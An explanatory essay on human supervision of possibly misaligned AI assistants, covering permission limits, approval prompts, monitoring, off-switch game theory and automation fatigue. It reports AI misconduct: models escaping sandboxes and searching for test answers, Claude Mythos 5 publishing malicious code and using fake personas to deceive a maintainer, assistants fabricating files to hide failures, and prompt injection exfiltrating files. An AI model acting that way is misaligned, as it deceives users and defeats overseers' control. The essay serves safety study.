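# Human supervision of a possibly misaligned AI assistant: what it can and cannot do

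## The assistant, its supervisor and the means of supervision

Human supervision of an AI assistant means that a person, the supervisor, watches what the assistant does for them and can stop it. An AI assistant is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as mail, a web browser, files and a command line (a window for typing commands to the computer). The supervisor is often also the user who set the task. Most of what a supervisor guards against is ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a request or attaching the wrong file. The harder case is a misaligned assistant, one that pursues goals its user or developer did not intend, whether or not it hides this.

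### The working loop, and why it needs access

An assistant keeps working through a task, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an explanation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the assistant plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is complete or it needs something from the person.

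*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw works, an open-source personal assistant that owners message through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. When a message arrives, a program on the owner's computer sends the chat history, the assistant's stored skills and the list of tools it may use to a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. The model either answers or names a tool, such as a mailbox search. If it names a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the material and calls the model again, repeating this until the task succeeds or fails.

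The model chooses an action and ordinary software carries it out. That software can also refuse the action, or hold it until a person approves. A weakness of this design is that the model receives emails from strangers, web pages and downloaded files in the same text as its owner's instructions.

People give an assistant access so that it can do the work as well as advise on it. In Anthropic's example, Claude is given a pile of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, Claude may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Without access to the expense software, it could read the receipts but not file them. OpenClaw's owners grant more access. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes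 an assistant that has full access to the machine it runs on, connects to mail and financial services, and rewrites its own memory and settings files as it works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better training has steadily lowered the chance of a failure, but the damage a single failure could do keeps growing as people grant more access.

Ruth, an invented but ordinary user, is a self-employed translator. Her assistant runs on her laptop, where it can use her mail, her browser, the command line and her password manager. She gives it orders from her phone, which is signed in to the same account. On the train she tells it to chase her unpaid invoices, and an hour later the phone shows a message that the reminders have gone out. Ruth is both the user and the only supervisor.

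Ruth's arrangement is close to a product on sale. Anthropic's help page *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains how a message from a phone can set Claude to work on a desktop computer with its files, apps and connected services. The user sees the outcome rather than every step, and gets a notification when the work is complete or Claude needs permission. She can open the session to see details. The page warns that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link could set off actions that nobody can undo, and advises people to consider what the assistant could do as well as what they intend it to do. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* suggests starting with trusted apps and keeping sensitive data out of it, but Ruth has been less careful and given her assistant access to a password manager.

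### Error, manipulation and misalignment

Suppose Ruth looks through her sent mail and finds that the assistant has forwarded a client's confidential contract to an address she does not recognise. There are at least three explanations.

The action may be an honest error, where the assistant confused two contacts with similar names. It may be manipulation by an outsider, most likely through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as an incoming email. Or it may be misalignment, where the action came from the model's own dispositions and neither Ruth nor an attacker asked for it. Misalignment need not look sinister. Anthropic's engineers report that some Claude models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off area meant to confine a program) to finish a task, and that others searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

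One assistant can go wrong in more than one of these ways within a month. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, which looks like a simple mistake. It also gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, without recognising that they were exploiting it.

Ruth's next step depends on the diagnosis. Mistakes involve no adversary, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, argues that ordinary engineering practice such as testing can therefore reduce them drastically. If someone manipulated the assistant, she has to find out how the instruction got in and close that route. If the assistant is misaligned, she also has to stop relying on its own explanation of what happened, which may be most of the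 evidence she has.

Logs rarely show why an assistant did something harmful. Anthropic's engineers point out that when a poisoned document leads an assistant to send data away, the log contains nothing notable beyond a successful, authorised request. An honest mistake would leave the same entry. The supervisor can even pass on the manipulation unknowingly. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste in a ready-made prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send off login credentials. Claude received the instruction as coming from its user and complied in 24 of 25 repetitions.

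Developers with far better evidence than Ruth's have also misjudged the cause. In the worst of several incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. It published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In July the company had called such incidents closer to operational failures, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Investigators then re-ran the model from chosen points with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now classes the episode as misalignment, a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having relied on the model's own statements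 to infer its beliefs.

That is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The model had been instructed to attack something with its usual safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in everyday use. Ruth still faces the same difficulty in diagnosing her assistant's behaviour, because she cannot re-run the assistant with the evidence changed or inspect the model's internal activity.

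The supervisor can still limit the damage without knowing the cause. Anthropic's engineers note that if a password never enters the assistant's working environment, nobody can extract it from there, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

### Four means, in order of time

Ruth can act before the assistant starts, just before it takes an action, while it is running, or after it has finished. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the information a person sees, the delay and the workload differ at each of these stages.

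**Limits set beforehand.** In Claude's apps, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. For example, the assistant may be free to read a calendar but have to ask before sending an invitation. Folder access can be read-only, or can allow changes but not deletions. Once set, a limit prevents whatever it covers without further attention from Ruth.

This holds only for limits that software enforces. The model may not follow a written instruction such as "never mail contracts to anyone new". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding assistants, and one of them said that the assistant sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. Most participants still steered with prompts, and some had never changed the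 default settings. Enforced limits also have gaps, because they block only what their authors foresaw and don't show what else the assistant does. Anthropic once let an assistant contact only approved internet addresses, including the company's own, and an outsider used hidden instructions to get files out through that address and into the outsider's account.

**Approval prompts.** The software holds one action and asks the supervisor to allow it. For a step that nobody can reverse, such as a payment or an email to a client, this is the last point at which a person can prevent the harm, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if the assistant acts first and asks afterwards, the person has only been notified and controls nothing.

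Approval prompts do not scale well to long chains of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action in such chains as impossible. It recommends fixed checkpoints matched to the risk and reversibility of each step, with looser requirements for assistants that have proved reliable. Too many harmless requests also cause approval fatigue, in which the supervisor gives each request less attention. One remedy is to make fewer requests that each cover more. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, can present its whole plan for editing and approval before it starts, though approval does not ensure that the assistant will keep to the plan. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and letting the others continue.

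In **live monitoring**, the supervisor watches the assistant work and can interrupt it. This rarely prevents the first harmful step, because she sees it only as it happens, but it can prevent later ones. Live monitoring is therefore more useful against gradual harm, such as the slow deletion of folders, than against harm done in one step, such as sending a single email.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied rarely monitored the assistant as it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the few who did skimmed it. Some relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting the assistant midway often failed, and one developer had settled on stopping it and starting over. The researchers suspect that people skipped monitoring because they had cut the work into small pieces that finished fast. That explanation seems right to me for the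 summer of 2025, when the interviews took place, and for this group, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. But it is not reassuring about longer tasks that run while the user is away, such as an afternoon of errands.

Limits on an assistant can also make it harder to monitor. When Anthropic enclosed its Cowork assistant in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, corporate security software could no longer monitor the assistant's activity there. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but the company concedes that this is not the same as watching live.

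**After-the-fact review.** Checking results and records can only discover harm that has already occurred. It can prevent the next harm and let Ruth reverse any part of the present one that can be undone. She can restore a deleted file from a backup, but she can't take the contract back from the stranger's inbox. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this asynchronous oversight, and distinguishes it from synchronous oversight, in which people can step in at once. In its study, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on the answers long after the students had read them.

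Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing results alone does not reliably catch errors, so somebody must assess the assistant's steps during the work. For example, Ruth's invoice reminders could be flawless on the day the contract went astray.

Unlike an approval prompt, a review can cover many actions together. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an assistant that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, a pattern the research leader would never have wanted. Approval prompts would not have caught this, because each refusal was defensible. Reviewing the week exposes the pattern only if she already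 knows what she is checking for. Baum and colleagues conclude that she should write down in advance what the delegation is for, what the assistant may do, which considerations count when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand decisions back to her. She should then revise this after every review. The example shows why checking single actions is not enough, but the argument is philosophical and nobody has yet tested the scheme on users like Ruth.

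### What an effective supervisor needs

None of these means does anything without a person able to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what must be true of the supervisor for that to happen. They arrive at four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- **Causal power.** The supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option.
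- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests their proper weight.

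On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective supervisor is one who is morally responsible and has the right intentions. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The conditions can fail together. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the result than those who had one.

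Ruth's intentions are mixed. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, as when a personnel manager must both hire the best candidates and monitor the hiring software for fairness. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar conflict in every user of an assistant, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to interrupt it. Every interruption takes up some of the time Ruth bought the assistant to save.

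Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder a supervisor, from training to time pressure. They say the list is incomplete, and it does not include a system that works against its supervisor. Ruth's assistant runs on the machine she would use to check on it and writes many of the messages by which she judges it, so it could affect several of the conditions at once.

Four disputes follow from this. The first is whether people notice that something is wrong, which requires staying attentive through hours in which nothing happens. The second is whether they understand what they notice, since Ruth may see a command scroll past and not know what it does. The third is whether her instruments are reliable. Epistemic access requires the screen, the log and the phone to give a true picture, and how far the assistant can alter that picture depends on the permissions she has granted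 it on each device. The fourth is whether she can stop the assistant in time and of her own free judgement. That requires a stop button that works even if the assistant resists being stopped, and a supervisor whom the assistant has not already talked out of pressing it.

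## The case for a human supervisor

Ruth's supervision can improve the outcome even if she is no cleverer or more careful than her assistant and makes more mistakes than it does, as long as her mistakes are different and she has the power to refuse. Her supervision also helps because she knows what she wanted, can take away the assistant's permissions, and can answer to her clients for what it did.

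### What a person adds

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the assistant's own caution lets through one harmful action in five, and Ruth, who reviews each proposed action, would miss two in five. If their errors are unrelated, 8% of harmful actions get past both, but if Ruth misses everything the assistant misses, 20% do and her review adds nothing. A second copy of the same model is likely to repeat many of the first copy's errors, because both had the same training and read the same text, including any instruction an outsider has hidden in it. Ruth has weaknesses of her own, but she would not obey a line in an email that tells language models to forward the mailbox.

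Ruth also knows things that nobody wrote down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that even an AI that understood a person's preferences perfectly might lack some fact she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. Suppose a client rang Ruth this morning to say he will pay on Friday, after a family funeral. The assistant could reasonably conclude from the records on the laptop that it should send him a stern reminder today, but Ruth would know that it shouldn't.

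There is some evidence from programming of how much such knowledge matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When sessions ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts at the same step, experts still reached verified success in 15% of them and novices in 4%. Expertise here meant command of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written code. The comparison probably overstates the experts' advantage. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so people who steered well were more likely to get a high rating.

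Finally, a human supervisor's role extends beyond any single task. Ruth can cut off the assistant's access to her mailbox or stop using it, without first having to win an argument about a particular action. She also bears the consequences of what it does. If a confidential contract reaches a stranger, the client will complain to Ruth, and may leave her or sue her, which gives her a reason to set tighter limits before the next job. Sterz and colleagues tie effective supervision to moral responsibility for the outcome, and laws that require oversight also place the duty on people. However, accountability doesn't prevent harm by itself, and if the supervisor had no chance of stopping an action, holding her accountable only gives others someone to blame.

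### The value of a veto

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. Their game has two players, a human and a robot, who can stand for Ruth and her assistant. The assistant has one action in mind. Its value to Ruth is U, a number that she can judge when she sees the action but could not have spelled out beforehand. The assistant moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing Ruth, which yields U.
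- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. Ruth then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.

The assistant's goal in this game is to do what is best for Ruth, but it is unsure what that is and has only a probability for each possible value of U.

If the assistant decides alone, it will act when the action's expected value E[U], the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is above zero, and otherwise do nothing. Deciding alone is therefore worth max(E[U], 0). If the assistant waits and Ruth judges correctly, she lets through the actions with a positive value and stops the rest, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Waiting is worth strictly more whenever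 the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result is related to a familiar theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to Ruth with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Without supervision, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A perfect veto, which blocks the action exactly when it would cause the loss, raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

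Real supervisors miss some harmful actions and stop some harmless ones. Let c be the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that Ruth stops, and f the false-stop rate, the share of harmless actions that she stops. She lets a harmless action through with probability 1 − f and a harmful one with probability 1 − c, so the action is worth 8(1 − f) − 6(1 − c). This is more than the unsupervised value of 2 exactly when f is less than 0.75c.

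| Supervisor | Catch rate c | False-stop rate f | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.05 | 7.0 |
| Misses half, but rarely stops harmless actions | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Catches little | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Stops one action in five at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

A supervisor more than doubles the value of this assistant even if she misses half of all harmful actions. This is the strongest point in favour of human supervision, because it means a supervisor can be far from vigilant and still be useful. But a supervisor who presses the button without regard to the assistant's action makes things worse, however often she presses it.

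How accurate a supervisor must be depends on the probability of harm and the stakes. If the harmful outcome has a probability of 1% instead of 20%, and the gains and losses stay the same, f must be below about 3% of c. A supervisor who catches 90% of the harm must then stop fewer than three in a hundred harmless actions to be worth having. If that 1% outcome would cause a loss of 900 instead of 30, the limit rises to about 91% of c, and almost any supervisor who does better than chance is worth having. These calculations leave out Ruth's time, which counts most against supervising low-stakes, harmless steps.

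A supervisor should therefore save her refusals for grave and irreversible actions, which may be few. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions, drawn from software that customers had built on Claude, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and almost half were software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. Ruth's assistant mostly sends emails, which Anthropic counts as irreversible, so the irreversible share of its actions would be far higher.

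### When the assistant has a reason to wait

The same calculation shows whether the assistant would choose to wait for Ruth. In the game, the assistant gains whatever she gains, so its incentive to defer is the value with supervision minus the value without it. In the example, this is 6 with a perfect veto and 6c − 8f with an imperfect one.

If the assistant is sure that the action is worth +10, it has no incentive to wait for Ruth's decision. She will either allow what it would have done anyway or stop it by mistake, so waiting has an expected loss of 10f. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant with no doubt about the value will defer only to a human who never errs. An assistant that is certain but mistaken has just as little reason to wait, because its incentive depends on what it believes the action is worth.

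Frequent human error removes it too. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child a big red off switch, because it is fairly clear what the car ought to do and the child can't tell good driving from bad. For an assistant whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer works out as

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

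Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is very unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the action's real value. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random.

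For convenience, the paper uses a bell curve and assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error. In that solution, the AI's choice depends on five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistant built to doubt itself more than the evidence warrants defers more readily but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. They also acknowledge that their model is limited because it treats Ruth's decision as the assistant's only source of information about what she wants. If the assistant could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites later work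 by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even a well-meaning AI to resist shutdown.

If the assistant is misaligned, Ruth's benefit from a veto is still 6c − 8f, because that sum counts only her gains and losses. But the assistant no longer has an incentive to respect the veto, because in the game that incentive comes from a goal it shares with Ruth. The mathematics therefore gives Ruth a good reason to want a veto over such an assistant, but no reason to expect it to wait for her unless other software makes it.

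### Many steps and limited attention

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but an assistant may take dozens of actions in a morning. Overman and Bayati extend the idea to long sequences in which asking and watching both take effort. At each step, the assistant chooses between *play* (acting on its own) and *ask* (deferring to the human), while the human simultaneously chooses between *trust* and *oversee*.

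| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant plays** | Planned action goes ahead | Planned action goes ahead |
| **Assistant asks** | Planned action goes ahead | Human may keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The model that proposes actions stays frozen, and learning happens only in the layer that decides when to ask the human. The method therefore suits a product whose model the user cannot retrain.

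Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that, under two conditions, if the assistant benefits from switching from *ask* to *play* in some situation, the switch cannot leave the human worse off. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared quantity rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own prospects whenever that player alone changes strategy. The human's prospects then equal the shared quantity plus a remainder that depends only on what the assistant does. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder does not shrink when the assistant stops asking, so the human gets no benefit from being asked for its own sake. When a switch benefits the assistant, neither the shared quantity nor the remainder falls, so the human's prospects do not fall either.

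The easiest way to meet both requirements is to give the two players identical rewards, but then the theorem is true almost by definition. Overman and Bayati also show that a weaker guarantee holds when the rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Their simulation uses γ = 0.99, which makes this limit 400κ, so small differences in aims can still allow a large loss.

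The researchers tested the scheme in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan of 15 by 15 squares divided into four rooms. A program first learned an efficient route from one corner to the opposite one. The researchers then froze the program and made a random quarter of the open squares forbidden, while keeping at least one safe route. Both players received a penalty of 50 for entering a forbidden square, 0.1 whenever the assistant asked and 0.05 whenever the human oversaw. The human corrected the assistant crudely, by picking a random safe move without knowing the way to the goal.

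Violations fell to zero over 10,000 rounds of training. At first the assistant often asked and the human often oversaw. Both became more selective after about 3,500 rounds, and by the end the asking and oversight happened mostly when the assistant was approaching a forbidden square. The assistant still reached the goal, but it took a longer route and scored lower on the original task than the unsafe program had.

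This shows that a supervisor who recognises danger can help even if she doesn't know how to do the job. Ruth can enforce a rule against deleting client folders, though she could not write a backup script. But the "human" in the experiment was a second learning program that shared the assistant's rewards exactly and never picked a forbidden square when it made corrections. People get tired, and Ruth has no complete list of actions to forbid. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the simulation is simple and that enforcing such a layer on a highly capable system would be a serious technical problem. They add that if a human can help only by halting the task, the assistant may learn not to ask for help.

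Another weakness, visible in the table of moves, is that oversight has no effect unless the assistant asks. If it never asks, the human wastes effort by overseeing, and if the human never oversees, the assistant wastes effort by asking. So if the assistant always chooses *play* and the human always chooses *trust*, the arrangement is stable even when the assistant enters forbidden squares, because neither can improve matters by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that the best stable arrangement is safe, but their learning method only guarantees that the players reach some stable arrangement. The players in the gridworld found a good one, but we would have to observe people and assistants in ordinary use to learn whether they do too.

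### What experienced users do

Anthropic's autonomy study offers the largest body of evidence, though Anthropic sells the product it studied. The study compared Claude Code users by their number of past sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the assistant run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often. The study counted a turn as the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

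Anthropic interprets this as a change of method that has made supervision more targeted. Beginners approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the assistant work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that rules should be judged by whether they leave people in a position to intervene, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

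The figures would also fit if people simply supervise less as they grow used to the tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. On software that customers had built themselves, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones, where one would want more. Anthropic thinks these estimates run high, because Claude sometimes identified a person in the transcript where there was none. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This could be because the assistant needed less correction or because people had stopped looking for mistakes.

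Anthropic mentions other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder work that needs more input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may only reflect people changing a setting. A selection effect is also possible. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such users are enthusiasts and may have been more willing to trust the assistant from the start.

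The most common reason users interrupted Claude, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. This is good evidence that users contribute what only they know. Stopping a harmful action does not appear among the common reasons, perhaps because harmful actions were rare or because nobody noticed them.

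An interruption rate alone cannot show whether a supervisor helps, because it includes both catches and false stops. In the worked example, a supervisor who stops 9% of all actions might be catching 45% of the harmful ones and stopping none of the others, which makes the action worth 4.7. She might also be stopping 9% of actions at random, which makes it worth 1.8, less than with no supervisor. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which of the interrupted turns were going wrong and how many of the uninterrupted ones were.

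I think the study supports Anthropic's account as it applies to steering, where the user notices that the work is drifting from what she asked for, but provides little evidence about guarding against an assistant that works against her. Software is also an easy case because, as Anthropic notes, people can test and compare code before they release it.

### A refusal that held

In July 2026 the maintainer of a public open-source project stopped a harmful action by an AI system that was actively deceiving people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a security exercise in which the models had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude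 Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to the project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir had posted a warning that the change contained hidden malware. Two accounts, both run by the model, replied that he was wrong, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request. Demir had come across the project while trying to improve his CV. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he had thought his opponent was human.

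One such case proves that a person with no special access can recognise a harmful action by a highly capable model and hold to his judgement under pressure, even without knowing what he is dealing with. But it gives almost no idea of how often people would manage this. A single success in a single trial is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any catch rate above 5%. AISI does not treat the case as reassuring either, and writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

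The institute's staff were supervising the model, not either of the two men, and they had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and they learned of it from a general security alert on the 28th. They then ended every run within about an hour, so the power to withdraw access worked once they knew. Until then, the project was protected by a rule the model could not get around, which was that no change went in without the maintainer's consent. Ruth would need to set a similar rule for her outbox to have the same protection.

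## The cases against relying on a human supervisor

A supervisor who catches half of all harmful actions is well worth having, but a real supervisor may not catch that many. Psychologists who study automation have found that people get worse at monitoring a machine the longer they do it. Legal and social researchers add that organisations often appoint a supervisor who has no real chance of preventing harm and then blame her when it happens. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect even an alert, well-equipped supervisor to miss the actions that matter most if the system knows much more than she does.

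### How watching wears people down

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

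An experienced operator can change a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner when he has to take over. By then something has gone wrong, and he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before they take over to develop one, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

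Something similar could happen to Ruth. When she chased her own invoices, she knew which clients paid late and what she had last written to each of them. After a year of leaving this to the assistant, she would have to look it all up before she could tell whether a proposed email was odd, which is hard to do on the train where she gets the approval prompt.

People lose attention much sooner than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites research going back to 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

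The supervisor may also lack the judgement to check the system's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". He can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so he can only ask whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the job, he has no sound basis for deciding that either.

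Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. But when a step fails, an AI assistant often tries another way, and the user may see only the finished task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which assistants concealed failures by using other sources in place of ones they could not reach, or by making up files.

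Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI assistants and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". One reason is that the user has several jobs at once. Ruth wants her reminders sent, but she must also approve actions, check their accuracy and safety, and foresee their consequences. Another is that the assistant produces material faster than she can read it. To follow it properly, she would have to read its reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and the exact instructions it gave them. She may be unable to find out even something as simple as why it changed its plan.

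People who learn a task with an assistant's help may also never acquire the knowledge they would need to supervise it. Experts rely on assistants too much as well, especially just outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer uses one to write in an unfamiliar language. Some of the evidence for lasting mental effects is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an assistant.

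Mitchell and colleagues also describe a loop that could make each new version of an assistant harder to supervise. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on signs of user satisfaction, such as approvals and completed tasks. Suppose a tired supervisor approves a plan that an alert one might have questioned, because the summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make it easier to approve without thinking. Nobody has to intend this, and a developer who looked only at approval rates could mistake it for progress. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not shown it operating in a product, but they cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which is one link in the loop.

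### Supporting the supervisor

If watching wears people down, changing the job could help. Mitchell and colleagues list measures for developers and for the organisations that use assistants, but many of these would be hard for someone in Ruth's position to adopt.

| Measure | How it works | Difficulty for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important decisions | The supervisor records her own view before seeing the assistant's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind | She can switch it off when she is in a hurry |
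| Batch review | The assistant finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together | This comes too late for emails and payments unless the software holds them |
| Planted errors | Somebody inserts known mistakes into the assistant's output and counts how many the supervisor catches | She would need another person or program to plant them |
| Breaks and rotation | Supervisors rest, swap tasks, or do the same task without the assistant | Nobody takes over while she rests |
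| Separating supervisor from beneficiary | The person who approves an action gains nothing from it | She works alone |

Breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors still work after the supervisor's judgement has slipped. Employers could also check whether people are spending less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of good supervision can stop being informative once people aim for it.

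Planting errors would provide a measured catch rate, which approval records lack. But Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. She mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since the operator still made the decisions and checking the aid added to his work. A few errors planted as a test should do less harm than a steady supply meant to hold attention. The test could also mislead if the assistant is misaligned. People plant the mistakes they can think of, so a supervisor might catch nearly all of them and still miss an action that the assistant chose because she was unlikely to notice it.

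A common reply to these arguments is that people will adapt to assistants, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an assistant asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that assistants are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Aviation offers better evidence of adaptation. According to the Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the profession learned to teach pilots how automation fails and to encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. Pilots had organised training, however, so their example supports deliberate measures more than waiting for people to adjust.

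Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem, and several of their own measures are tools. But a better interface doesn't give a supervisor rest or a colleague. A tired supervisor doesn't read a better explanation any more carefully, and the explanation can be wrong or sway her before she has formed her own opinion.

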